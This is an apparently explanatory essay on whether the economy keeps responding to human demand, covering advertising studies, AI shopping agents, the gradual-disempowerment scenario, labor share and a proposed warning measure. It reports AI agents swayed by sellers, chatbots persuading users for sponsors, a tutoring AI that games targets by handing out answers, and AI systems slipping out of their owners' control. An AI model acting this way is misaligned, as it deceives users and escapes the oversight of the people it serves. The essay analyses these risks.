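Grabowski tested whether advertising raises demand, using national accounts for consumption from 1956 to 1972 and spending on television, magazine and newspaper ads. In a simple analysis, advertising appeared to raise demand in several categories. Once he allowed for the effect of sales on advertising, and for advertising by other industries, advertising's effect on demand remained significant only in a few very heavily advertised categories. Sales strongly predicted advertising in almost every category.

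This evidence favors Solow, but not decisively. A foundation of advertising agencies paid for part of the research, and advertisers had an interest in a finding that they did not control what people bought. Grabowski also warned that his models suited nondurable goods best, so they are a weak test of Galbraith's claims about cars. With only 17 years of data, he could easily have missed a modest effect.

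East Germany provides a cleaner comparison because geography determined who could receive Western television before reunification. Its commercials showed goods that East Germans mostly could not buy. Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016), in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, compared what people with and without access to Western television bought after reunification. Those with access had not consumed significantly more overall, but they had spent more on the kinds of goods that Western companies had advertised heavily. This difference disappeared by 1998.

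So television can apparently shift demand between categories, which Solow doubted, as well as between brands. The programs may have contributed to the effect along with the commercials, since they also showed Western kitchens and clothes. The effect may have disappeared because the influence of the old commercials wore off, or because the other East Germans caught up after several years in which both groups saw the same commercials.

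### Does advertising raise total spending?

If advertising made people want more of everything, they might save less or work longer. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, tested whether advertising affects total consumption, with quarterly American data from 1956 to 1975. They used Granger's definition of causation, under which advertising "causes" consumption if past advertising and past consumption together forecast consumption more accurately than past consumption alone does.

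Ashley and colleagues built forecasting models from the first 15 years of data and tested them on the last five. Adding past consumption to the advertising forecasts cut their average squared error by 26 percent. Adding past advertising to the consumption forecasts cut their error by only 5 percent, which could easily have been chance. They concluded that changes in consumption seemed to cause changes in advertising, and found no significant evidence of the reverse. They called the evidence for the first claim "hardly overwhelming", since a result that strong would arise by chance up to about 9 percent of the time.

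Granger's definition of causation is about whether one thing helps predict another, which can differ from whether changing one would change the other. By his test, a barometer that improves weather forecasts causes storms, unless the forecaster already knows the air pressure. A real cause can also fail the test. When a thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees, the heating goes up and down all winter, but these changes do not help predict the temperature, even though the heating controls it. Advertising would also appear to have no effect if companies used it to cancel every change in taste.

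Ashley and colleagues thought it unlikely that thousands of uncoordinated companies would together keep total consumption steady. If they had, advertising would have risen after consumption fell, but in the data it tended to rise after consumption rose.

This is perhaps the closest thing to a direct test of w for the economy as a whole, and it points away from Galbraith. A company that always spends a fixed percentage of its revenue on advertising will cut back when people lose interest in its product, which makes the fall in demand slightly worse. If people's tastes change by T percent and advertising then changes in proportion to demand, the total shift at an unchanged price is:

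D = T + e_a × D

D = T / (1 − e_a)

With an elasticity of 0.1, a 10 percent fall in taste becomes an 11.1 percent fall in demand, so w is −0.11. With an elasticity of 0.023, w is about −0.02. Sellers who follow this rule slightly amplify changes in taste instead of canceling them. But total spending is a crude guide to any one industry, and carmakers might resist a fall in sales even if most companies do not.

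Later studies found more of an effect on total spending. Molinari and Turino, in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, describe the later tests as inconclusive, with some evidence that advertising and consumption each help to predict the other. In their model of the American economy, fitted to data from 1976 to 2006, advertising raises consumption by 6.8 percent in the long run and working hours by 11 percent. People in the model work more to buy more, and they end up worse off because the extra work outweighs the extra goods.

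That conclusion resembles Galbraith's dependence effect, but Molinari and Turino assume part of it in their model, where advertising works by making people dissatisfied with what they have. If advertising instead told people about products they would be glad to find, the same rise in consumption could leave them better off. The data can help estimate how much more people buy, but they cannot show whether an ad informed people or made them dissatisfied.

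Using Italian data from 1980 to 2000, Marattin (2008), in *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption*, estimated that the elasticity of total consumption with respect to advertising was 0.034 in the short term and 0.16 in the long term. The long-term figure is hard to believe, because it implies that if Italian companies had halved their advertising, people would eventually have cut their total spending by about 10 percent. It is also several times the long-term effect that Shapiro and colleagues found for a typical brand, even though total consumption, unlike a brand's sales, can't grow by taking customers from rivals.

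Neither kind of study can rule out that a lifetime of advertising makes people care more about buying things. Brand studies compare weeks with more and fewer ads, among people who have seen ads since childhood. Ashley and colleagues noted that their method was poorly suited to detecting very slow effects, such as a change in culture. The East German study comes closer, because one group had seen far less Western advertising. It found no lasting difference, but everyone it followed was by then living among the same shops and commercials.

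### The power to rearrange what people see

An advertiser has to win people's attention, but a search engine or online store already has it and decides what they see first. In *Performative Power* (2022), the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed "performative power" as a measure of this kind of influence.

To calculate it, start with a group of participants, such as a store's customers, and some data about each one, such as what she buys. Write z(u) for the data about participant u as things are, and z_f(u) for what the data would be if the company made a change f to its algorithm. Then choose a way of measuring the distance between the two. Performative power is the largest average distance that any available change would produce:

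performative power = maximum over f of [average over u of dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Suppose an online bakery could sort its breads by price, by rating or by its own profit. The distance is 1 if a customer buys a different bread as a result and 0 otherwise. If sorting by price would change what 5 percent of customers buy, sorting by rating 12 percent and sorting by profit 30 percent, the bakery's performative power is 0.3, the largest of the three shares.

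The measure doesn't require deciding which companies compete in the same market, often the hardest part of an antitrust case about a digital platform. It does require a list of changes the company could make. Because the measure is the largest effect of any change on the list, the known effect of one change gives a lower bound. A study of how much clicks fall when a result drops down the page can therefore serve as evidence, even if it had a different purpose.

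*Performative Power* also describes when a platform has reason to steer its users. A company with little power over its users does best by serving them as they are, while one with a lot of power may gain by steering them toward more profitable behavior. In the paper's model, power is highest under monopoly. It grows when the company can treat each person differently and shrinks when people can go elsewhere. These conditions distinguish Galbraith's two sequences better than company size does.

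Performative power measures how much a platform could change its customers' behavior, while the seller offset, w, measures how much of a change in tastes sellers actually cancel. A store that could redirect 30 percent of its customers might never try, but its performative power still limits its w. Suppose 10 in every 100 customers come to prefer rye to white bread. If the store can change the purchases of at most 3 in 100, it can cancel at most three tenths of the shift, so its w cannot exceed 0.3. If it can change the purchases of 30 in 100, it might cancel the whole shift.

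*Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the placement of search results as an example of how a platform might steer visitors toward certain products. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt tested how the order of search engine results affects clicks. Volunteers installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their results at random, without telling them when. Because the order was random, any difference in clicks had to come from the arrangement. The top result lost a large share of its clicks when the extension moved it down even one place.

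This effect is far stronger than that of a few extra television ads, and it costs the search engine almost nothing to produce. But clicking takes little effort, and someone who clicks on the second result may return to the first before buying, so the effect on purchases is probably smaller than the effect on clicks.

### When software does the shopping

People can now ask an AI agent to find and buy products for them. The agent could weaken sellers' influence, since it can read every listing and has no childhood memories of advertising. But it could also give sellers a new way to influence purchases.

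An AI agent carries out its user's wishes if its purchases change when the user wants something different, but stay the same when only a seller's payments or the order of the listings change. If payments alter what it buys, it is carrying out the seller's wishes instead. It may also follow a habit of its own, such as picking whatever is at the top of the page, which serves neither the user nor any particular seller.

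In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues gave AI agents shopping tasks in a mock online store and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings, reviews and labels. Every model they tested favored products in the top row, though different models preferred different columns. The agents were less likely to buy products marked as sponsored and more likely to buy products the store endorsed. Like people, they favored lower prices and higher ratings, but some models responded much more strongly than others.

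AI agents tend to avoid sponsored products, which suggests that ordinary advertising may work badly on them. But they also tend to choose endorsed products, and the store can use this to influence them because it decides which products to endorse. Sellers can also influence agents through product descriptions. When Allouah and his colleagues let a seller's own AI make small changes to a description, the product could gain a substantial share of the agents' purchases.

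Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. A business in such a market would have more reason to spend money on replying faster than on offering what customers want.

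Both studies used artificial markets and models from 2025. Newer models may lack these quirks or have others, and a store can change its page to suit the model. The more lasting concern is that many people may use the same model. The quirks of a thousand separate shoppers partly cancel out, but a single model shopping for all of them would shift their purchases in the same direction.

A habit like this also weakens the effect of people's tastes on production. Suppose agents buy whatever is at the top of the page 30 percent of the time and follow their users' wishes otherwise. If users come to want 10 percent more rye and the page order stays the same, purchases of rye at the old price rise by only about 7 percent. With the town's k of 0.75, bakers would bake about 5 percent more rye instead of 7.5 percent.

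Anyone can give an agent the same request many times under different conditions, which is impossible with a human shopper because she remembers what she bought yesterday. Suppose an agent buys rye in 95 of 100 trials when the user asks for rye and in 5 of 100 when she asks for white. Her request changes the outcome by 90 percentage points. Suppose a white-bread bakery then pays the agent's developer, and the two figures fall to 60 and 3. Her request now changes the outcome by only 57 points, so the payment has removed 33/90, or 37 percent, of her influence. This comparison measures w directly for this one purchase.

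The trial would miss any influence that comes before the request. Someone who asks a chatbot which bread is healthiest may leave the conversation wanting white, and an agent that then buys white bread is carrying out her wishes. The chatbot can tailor its reasons to what she has just told it, and she may take them for neutral advice. To measure this persuasion, researchers would need a different experiment, in which they randomly assign people to chatbots with or without a product to promote and compare what they then choose.

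Companies now have a commercial reason to mix advice and advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. It said it would label the ads, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not let them influence those answers. If it keeps this promise, the ads will be much like those beside ordinary search results. Users would find it hard to notice if a company broke such a promise, because they see only the answers they get, not what the chatbot would have told them without the advertiser.

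## How an AI-run economy could stop responding to human demand

In the cases so far, people nearly always paid for the goods in the end, even if a seller or an AI agent influenced their choices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if people earned and spent a shrinking share of the economy's money.

Kulveit and colleagues start their argument from two links: people's wages pay for what they consume, and their consumption gives companies a reason to make what people want. A shopper can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for their own gain, and she can pay for it mainly because she does useful work too. The researchers put consumer spending at about 70 percent of American output and wages at about 60 percent, and take this as a sign that the economy is mainly people producing things for other people.

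If AI systems could do most jobs better and more cheaply, companies would pay for computing instead of wages. People would then have less to spend, so their preferences would have less influence on what the economy makes. That influence would weaken further as AI operators bought more of the output and AI systems made more of the buying decisions. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could also do the work that people would move to.

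An AI-run economy could stop responding to human demand even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each company has a commercial reason to hand more decisions to AI. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which would leave companies with fewer skilled workers and more need for AI.

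People also influence production as workers, since they can strike or refuse to make something they think is harmful. A company with AI workers can ignore such strikes and refusals. A refusal to work lowers the elasticity of supply, as it did with the baker who disliked rye, so replacing reluctant workers with AI could raise k even though people would lose a way to influence what companies make.

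### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay well off, or even get richer, but lose their share of economic influence. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people buy 70 of them. If output grows to 1,000 units and people buy 140, their disempowerment is relative, because they consume twice as much as before but their share of output has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent. Their disempowerment would be absolute if they could buy only 20 of the 1,000 units and needed 30 to live decently.

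People might not notice relative disempowerment when they shop. Bakers would still sell bread only to people, and would still switch to rye if their customers did. But people would lose influence over things that AI operators also buy, such as electricity and land, and over what the economy as a whole produces. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy in which almost all activity serves AI operations, including calculations that people neither understand nor have any use for. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody is poorer than today, because people could no longer direct those resources to their own ends, although someone who cares only about living standards might not mind.

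Kulveit and colleagues describe two main ways people could become poorer in absolute terms. AI operators could outbid them for scarce resources, or companies could stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on because serving AI operators pays better. The second seems unlikely without the first. A drug factory must cover its fixed costs, and whether it can depends on how much people spend rather than on their share of all spending. If people's spending has doubled, the factory can stay open even though their share has fallen to 14 percent. It may have to close if people have less to spend, or if AI operators have bid up the price of its land, power and equipment.

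Economists disagree about whether wages would fall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) summarizes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Total wages end up at least as high as before, but their share of output approaches zero because computing keeps expanding. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a scenario in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If they are right, rising wages early in automation would not mean that wages will stay high.

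### When people have a smaller share of the spending

As with the students and their pizza, people's effect on an industry's output depends on their share of its purchases. Suppose people buy 80 of the 100 units produced of some material, and k is 0.5. If people want 10 percent more, output rises by 4 percent, or 4 units. Now suppose AI operators' purchases have raised output to 400 units, of which people still buy 80. The same change in taste still raises output by 4 units, but that is now only 1 percent.

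People have as much influence as before over how much is made for them, but a quarter as much over the industry as a whole. The first kind of influence is probably what matters for bread, while the second matters more for questions such as how many power plants a country builds.

Chen models how automation could reduce people's spending, using a quantity called "Ghost GDP":

Ghost GDP = growth of output − growth of total labor income

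Ghost GDP is the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of labor income, so it is 3 percentage points if output grows by 5 percent and labor income by 2 percent. Despite the name, it does not mean that any of the output is unreal. If both growth rates use the same prices, Ghost GDP is the rate at which labor's share of output is falling. Chen reports that the American labor share has fallen about 19 percent from its 1960 peak, so Ghost GDP has averaged roughly a third of a percentage point a year.

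To get from wages to spending, Chen assumes that people spend a fraction c of each dollar they earn from work but only 1 − c of each dollar of income from capital, such as profits. If labor's share of output is s, then:

consumption / output = c × s + (1 − c) × (1 − s)

If c is 0.9, people spend 90 cents of each dollar of wages and 10 cents of each dollar of profit. If labor's share of output then halves from 60 percent to 30 percent, consumption falls from 58 percent of output to 34 percent.

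This result depends heavily on how much owners spend, and there is no economic reason why the two fractions should add up to 1. If owners spent 50 cents of each dollar of profit, consumption would fall only from 74 to 62 percent of output. Owners would probably spend more if many ordinary households held shares in AI companies than if a few billionaires did.

Chen also concludes that money changes hands less often as labor's share falls, which could cause a recession. But the formula for this rate counts only consumption and transfers. If owners spend their profits on data centers, that money circulates too, and total demand need not fall. People could then lose influence during a boom and, without a recession, might not notice. This is closer to the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

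Chen's result also requires that the government not replace the lost wages. In the example, workers lose income equal to 30 percent of output. If the government took that amount from owners and gave it to people who spend 90 cents of each dollar, consumption would return to 58 percent of output.

Taxes on wages could not raise this much. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of output:

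maximum labor tax revenue / output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here ε measures how strongly taxable labor income responds to taxes. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of output to 23 percent when labor's share halves, and the government also has other expenses. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, labor earns little but people are still the main consumers. In the second, AI systems both produce and consume. For the first stage, Irwin and colleagues favor taxes on consumption, including a tax on the use of AI models.

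Irwin and colleagues also worry that a government funded by AI revenue would have less reason to look after its citizens, and compare such a government to those of oil states. They overstate the comparison by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Some oil states fund generous public services. Such spending could prevent absolute disempowerment, but people would depend on the government's willingness to continue it.

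If AI makes goods cheaper, falling prices could also make up for lost wages, as Chen acknowledges. This helps less with debts and with services that AI does not make much cheaper. Suppose a family earns and spends $4,000 a month, including $1,500 on its mortgage. If its income falls by 10 percent and everything except the mortgage gets 10 percent cheaper, the same spending costs $3,750, which is $150 more than its new income. Sellers may also keep cost savings instead of lowering prices, as makers of American consumer products mostly did between 2006 and 2019.

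New kinds of work could keep labor's share from falling. People might supervise AI systems, for example, or cheaper legal advice might bring lawyers many more clients. Chen notes that new tasks have historically created about as much work as machines took away. The model includes this effect but assumes that each further improvement in AI adds less new work than the one before.

In Chen's worst case, lost wages reduce sales, companies respond by automating faster, and labor's share falls to zero. The short proof of this contains an error, because its stability equation makes labor's share more stable when workers are displaced faster, the opposite of what Chen claims. The worst case is also hard to reconcile with Chen's assumption that AI will eventually do only about half of all tasks. Chen calls the model a stress test rather than a forecast. Chen's simpler claim, that labor's share falls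 if AI removes work faster than new work appears, does not depend on the faulty proof.

It also matters who pays for the new jobs. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep earning money from things like live theater and handmade goods, which others value because a person made them. When the owner of an AI company buys a theater ticket, some AI profit becomes an actor's wage. If actors and potters buy only from each other, their combined share of the economy's spending does not rise.

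### Competing with AI operators for electricity

People can lose out even if their incomes don't fall, because AI operators may compete with them for scarce inputs. Suppose AI operators use 20 percent of a region's electricity and people use the rest. Suppose also that the price elasticity of supply is 0.3, and that the price elasticity of demand is 0.4 for people but only 0.1 for the operators, perhaps because leaving expensive chips idle would cost them more than paying a higher price for electricity.

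The elasticity of demand for the whole market is the average of the two, weighted by use:

e_d = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

If AI operators come to want 50 percent more electricity at the current price, total demand rises by a fifth of that, or 10 percent. The usual formulas then give the changes in price and output:

p = 10% / (0.3 + 0.34) = 15.6%

q = 0.3 × 15.6% = 4.7%

People respond to the higher price by using less:

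−0.4 × 15.6% = −6.3%

AI operators end up using about 48 percent more electricity. About half of the increase comes from new production, and the other half is electricity that people used before. People pay about 8 percent more in total for 6.3 percent less electricity. Power companies' revenue rises by about 21 percent, so people who own shares in them may gain more than they lose.

These figures are a linear approximation, which is less accurate for an increase as large as 50 percent. If all three elasticities stayed constant along their curves, the price would rise by 16.7 percent and output by 4.7 percent, while people's use would fall by 6.0 percent.

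How much people lose depends mostly on how easily producers can expand. In the next table, only the elasticity of supply changes.

| Elasticity of supply (e_s) | Change in price | Change in output | Change in people's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed supply, such as land) | +29.4% | 0 | −11.8% |
| 0.3 (the electricity example) | +15.6% | +4.7% | −6.3% |
| 2 | +4.3% | +8.5% | −1.7% |
| Infinite | 0 | +10% | 0 |

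Electricity would probably move down the table over time, as companies built more power plants. A single jump in AI demand is therefore unlikely to leave people permanently short of power. Shortages could last if AI operators' demand kept growing faster than companies could build plants, or if the plants needed something that nobody can make more of, such as suitable land.

The value of k rises from 0.47 before the increase to 0.49 after it, because the operators, who hardly react to price, now make up more of the market. Looking only at k would miss the problem, since production responds slightly better to demand overall while people's share of that demand has fallen from 80 percent to 72 percent.

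### When AI systems make the purchases

People could also keep their money but stop deciding how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to let AI systems choose their investments, suppliers and staff, and consumers to rely on AI to choose products. They add that financial markets may become too fast for people to take part in.

People can sometimes hand over a decision without losing influence. A household's shopping agent can buy what the household asked for, though sellers can sometimes sway it. A bakery's flour buyer is supposed to choose what the bakery's customers will pay for, regardless of her own tastes. An AI system that does this job as well as she does leaves the customers with as much influence as before, and one that predicts their tastes better gives them more.

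An AI-run economy could stop responding to human demand if nobody can tell whether AI systems are doing what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues argue that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy", where measured output grows explosively while people lose control of what it is for. AI makes work cheaper, but checking that work takes time from experienced people, who remain scarce, so companies are tempted to use AI agents whose work nobody has checked.

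An agent may hit every target it is given and still not achieve what the targets were meant to achieve. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an educational AI that keeps students happy by subtly giving them the answers. Parents see that their children are satisfied and keep paying, and may find out only years later that the children never learned algebra.

They estimate the amount of such failed work with a simple formula, written here with different letters:

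X = (1 − a) × (1 − v) × L

The amount of unchecked work that departs from people's intentions is X = (1 − a)(1 − v)L, where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, v is the share of it that people can check, and a is how closely the agents follow people's intentions, from 0 to 1. If agents do 100 units of work, people can check 60 percent of it and a is 0.9, then X is 4. If agents later do 300 units, people can check only 30 percent and a falls to 0.7, then X rises to 63.

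The model subtracts X from the output available for other uses:

growth of capital = output − people's consumption − X − depreciation

If total output grew from 100 to 150 while X grew from 4 to 63, official statistics would show 50% growth even though the amount left for people and useful investment had fallen from 96 to 87.

This subtraction assumes that each unit of failed work wastes exactly one unit of output. A useless tutoring session might waste only the fee and some electricity, while a hidden flaw in power grid software could do far more damage than the software was worth. The model explains how the waste could grow, but nobody has measured it.

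The model also has a tipping point, beyond which another agent wastes more than it adds. If m is the value of one more unit of checked work, this happens when:

m × v = (1 − a) × (1 − v)

When people can check less of the work, they have to trust agents more to do what was intended. Suppose m is 0.5. If people check half of the work, agents are worth adding as long as a is above 0.5. If people check only a fifth, a has to be above 0.875.

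Catalini and colleagues think companies will check AI agents' work too little because others bear much of the harm from failures. Using a second AI system as the checker costs little, but it may miss the same errors as the first. People may also get worse at checking, because fewer junior employees will become experts if AI does the work they used to learn from. The remedies Catalini and colleagues propose include making companies liable for failures, building better tools for inspecting what agents did, and training people on simulated cases.

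Consumers might still do most of the buying in a hollow economy, and k might be high. If parents want more tutoring, companies supply more of it. But parents can't tell a tutor that teaches algebra from one that doesn't, so their wish for children who understand algebra has little effect. A bakery that sells bad bread loses its customers within days, so the problem should be worst for goods whose faults take years to appear.

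### Do machines buy things for people in the end?

One could object that machines buy nothing for their own sake. An AI operator buys electricity to answer questions that people pay for, or to plan a bakery's deliveries, and input-output analysis would trace this electricity to people's purchases. A company that builds a data center expects customers later. Its profits belong to shareholders, who are people and can spend them. On this view, a fall in consumption's share of output only means that people are saving more.

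Much of what AI companies buy today probably follows human preferences. One test is whether production would change if people wanted something else. If people stopped paying for chatbots, the companies that run them would sooner or later buy less electricity, so that part of the demand for electricity depends on what people want.

The objection is weaker if AI companies keep reinvesting their profits and mostly sell to each other. A shareholder who would rather have a house can sell her shares, but the buyer then has that much less to spend, and the company keeps buying computers. Shareholders as a group can consume the profits only if companies pay them out. If many shareholders try to sell, share prices fall, and companies that need investors' money may have to cut back. A company that pays for its expansion out of profit would be under much less pressure to do so.

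Competition could keep companies reinvesting their profits even if nobody liked the result. A company that pays large dividends while its rivals expand may fall behind and lose the profits that funded them. Countries in an arms race are in a similar position. People's savings would then pay for more machines year after year, and the consumption they were saving for might never come.

Purchases by AI systems also stop representing people if the systems' owners don't actually control them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do too much work, too quickly, for people to oversee closely, and they mention that some systems might effectively own themselves. If such a system earned money and decided how to spend it, changes in human tastes would affect its purchases only by changing what it could earn from people.

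If a few people own and actually control most AI companies, production still follows human preferences, but mostly those of the owners. This would leave most people with little influence, and statistics on total human spending could easily miss it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the existing debate has often focused on this concentration of power among people.

Some might welcome a shift toward AI consumption if AI systems had interests that mattered in their own right. Catalini and colleagues leave open whether AI consumption has value of its own, using a parameter that runs from 0, where it has none, to 1, where it counts as the consumption of humanity's successors. People would lose the same amount of influence over production whatever the parameter's value.

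### What American figures for 2026 show

Official figures do not yet show consumer spending falling as a share of output. Americans spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Total output was $33.0 trillion, according to *Gross Domestic Product* from the data site Equibles. Consumption was 67.6 percent of output, up from 67.4 percent a year earlier.

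These were first estimates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth rate of output before inflation adjustment from 5.6 to 6.2 percent a year. It also revised consumer spending upward, so consumption's share is still at least 67.5 percent.

A steady share does not prove that production responds to consumers. In the town where an official always ordered 1,000 white loaves, consumers bought every loaf. A purchase also counts the same toward the share whether a person or an AI agent chose it, and whether the money came from wages, investments or a loan.

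Labor's share of output has fallen further, to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Bureau's main series normally covers only businesses outside farming, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy.

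Labor's share falls when pay per hour grows more slowly than the value of what workers produce in an hour. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This figure does not show whether AI is responsible. Labor's share was falling long before modern AI, which Chen attributes to globalization, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very successful firms.

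Consumption has held up while labor's share has fallen, so other income or borrowing must have made up for some of the missing wages. Consumption therefore seems to depend less on wages than it does in the simple version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. That dependence might grow again if labor's share fell much further, since many households have little income besides wages and government benefits.

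The official accounts give no figure for AI-related investment as a share of output, but they do show how fast some related categories are growing. According to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026), investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter (about 8 percent over the three months), software at 9.6 percent, and research and development at 7.5 percent.

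These categories include ordinary office computers and payroll software but leave out the buildings that house AI chips. American companies also import many of the chips, so AI investment can be a larger share of what Americans buy than of what they produce. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report that estimates AI investment raised American output by 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. That figure is AI investment's contribution to growth, not its share of output.

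Some weak signs could also point to competition for scarce inputs. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centers displaced home building. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Both could be right if borrowing by AI companies has helped push up interest rates, but growth figures alone can't show whether it has. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market*, notes that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in September. One month doesn't show a trend, though, and spending for the whole quarter grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the first estimate.

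## A warning measure: calculation, false alarms and missed cases

A steady share of consumer spending, like the one in the American figures for 2026, does not show whether production would change if people wanted something else. A better warning measure would combine three quantities: the human demand share (s_h), the fraction of demand that comes from people's own consumption; the share of a demand shift that reaches production (k); and the seller offset (w), the fraction of a change in taste that sellers cancel. This combination is the reference's own illustration, not an established statistic.

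### Two ways to measure the response

Suppose people come to want T percent more of a good at its current price, for a reason that has nothing to do with sellers. Sellers cancel a fraction w of this, which leaves (1 − w) × T. People make only a share s_h of the purchases, so total demand rises by s_h × (1 − w) × T percent, and output rises by k times that. For each 1 percent change in people's tastes, the percentage change in output is:

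response of total output = s_h × k × (1 − w)

One can also ask how many extra units producers make for each extra unit that people want. The human demand share then drops out:

response per unit wanted = k × (1 − w)

Suppose an industry makes 100 units, of which people buy 50 and AI operators buy 50. People then want 10 percent more, or 5 extra units. If w is 0.4, sellers talk them out of 2 of these, leaving 3. If k is 0.3, producers make 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 more units. Total output grows by 0.9 percent after a 10 percent change in taste, a response of 0.09. Measured instead as the share of the 5 extra units that producers make, the response is 0.18.

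The response of total output tracks people's relative influence over an industry, while the response per unit wanted tracks whether they can still get what they ask for. The next table shows how both might decline. The starting value of k comes from the pork example, and the other values are invented.

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human demand share (s_h) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of a demand shift that reaches production (k) | 0.52 | 0.3 |
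| Seller offset (w) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Response of total output | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Response per unit wanted | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Simple subtraction can't show how much each part contributed to the fall from 0.42 to 0.09, because the answer depends on the order of the changes. If the human demand share falls first, it lowers the response by 0.19. If it falls last, it lowers it by only 0.07. Logarithms avoid this problem, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts:

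ln(0.09 / 0.421) = ln(0.5 / 0.9) + ln(0.3 / 0.52) + ln(0.6 / 0.9)

−1.543 = −0.588 − 0.550 − 0.405

The falling human demand share accounts for about 38 percent of the decline, the weaker supply response for 36 percent and the seller offset for 26 percent. The weaker supply response accounts for 58 percent of the decline in the response per unit wanted, and the seller offset accounts for 42 percent.

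This split is useful because the parts need different remedies. Redistributing income might raise s_h, building power plants might raise k, and rules on advertising or AI agents might lower w. But the split doesn't show what caused the decline, because a single cause, such as rapid growth in AI operators' purchases, could change s_h and k together.

Both measures can also show little or no decline while people lose out. In the electricity example, AI operators' extra demand raised k from 0.47 to 0.49 and lowered people's share of the market from 80 to 72 percent. If sellers cancel nothing, the response of total output falls only from 0.38 to 0.35 and the response per unit wanted rises slightly, but people use 6.3 percent less electricity than before. Where people and AI operators compete for the same input, one also needs to know how much people get and what they pay for it.

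### Where the numbers would come from

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes most of what an economist needs to estimate s_h. BEA updates its input-output tables in late September each year, and an economist can use the Leontief inverse to calculate a human demand share for each industry from them. The tables separate households from businesses and governments, but they do not show whether a person or an AI system chose a purchase. They also count both a data center's computers and a bakery's ovens as investment.

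Calculating k requires output and prices by industry. BEA (2026) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) jointly publish an account of each industry's output and inputs. The April 2026 edition ended with 2024, so a fall in k could be more than a year old before it appeared in the data.

Price data arrive sooner and can give an early hint about k, because BLS reports what producers charge every month. When people want 10 percent more pork, the price should rise by about 2.4 percent if k is 0.52. If k has dropped to 0.3 and buyers are as price-sensitive as before, it should rise by about 3.6 percent. BLS separates final demand from intermediate demand, but final demand includes investment goods, so the final demand prices are not purely consumer prices.

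Official statistics don't measure w, so researchers would need experiments to measure it, such as the randomized trials of AI agents and chatbots suggested earlier. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, that resemble the suggested chatbot trial. People chose e-books randomly selected for sponsorship much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had sponsored placement in ordinary search results.

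Salvi and colleagues also let participants keep their book or take $1 instead, and found no significant difference between the groups. The persuasion may therefore have done buyers little harm, although a choice over one dollar is a crude test. The experiments show that chatbots can move demand, which is a condition for a high w, but not how much of an independent change in taste sellers would cancel.

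The measures should cover different types of goods separately, because an average can hide a serious loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in an AI-dominated economy some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could be abundant while resource-intensive goods become expensive or unavailable. Suppose the response per unit wanted starts at 0.47 for all goods. If it then rises to 0.65 for entertainment and similar goods, which make up 70 percent of spending, and falls to 0.05 for necessities, which make up the other 30 percent, the average is still 0.47.

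| Type of good | Data for s_h | Data for k | Data for w | Figures to report alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday goods, such as bread and clothes | Input-output tables | Output and prices after a change in taste | Purchases with and without ads, rankings and AI agents | New products launched |
| Necessities, such as basic food, housing and medicine | Input-output tables, with household purchases split by income | The same, over several years | The same, plus tests of chatbots that give health or money advice | Amounts that the poorest households get |
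| Contested inputs, such as land, energy and chips | Property, meter and sales records that separate AI operators from other buyers | New capacity, permits and legal limits | Tests on the final goods that use these inputs | Amounts people use and prices they pay |

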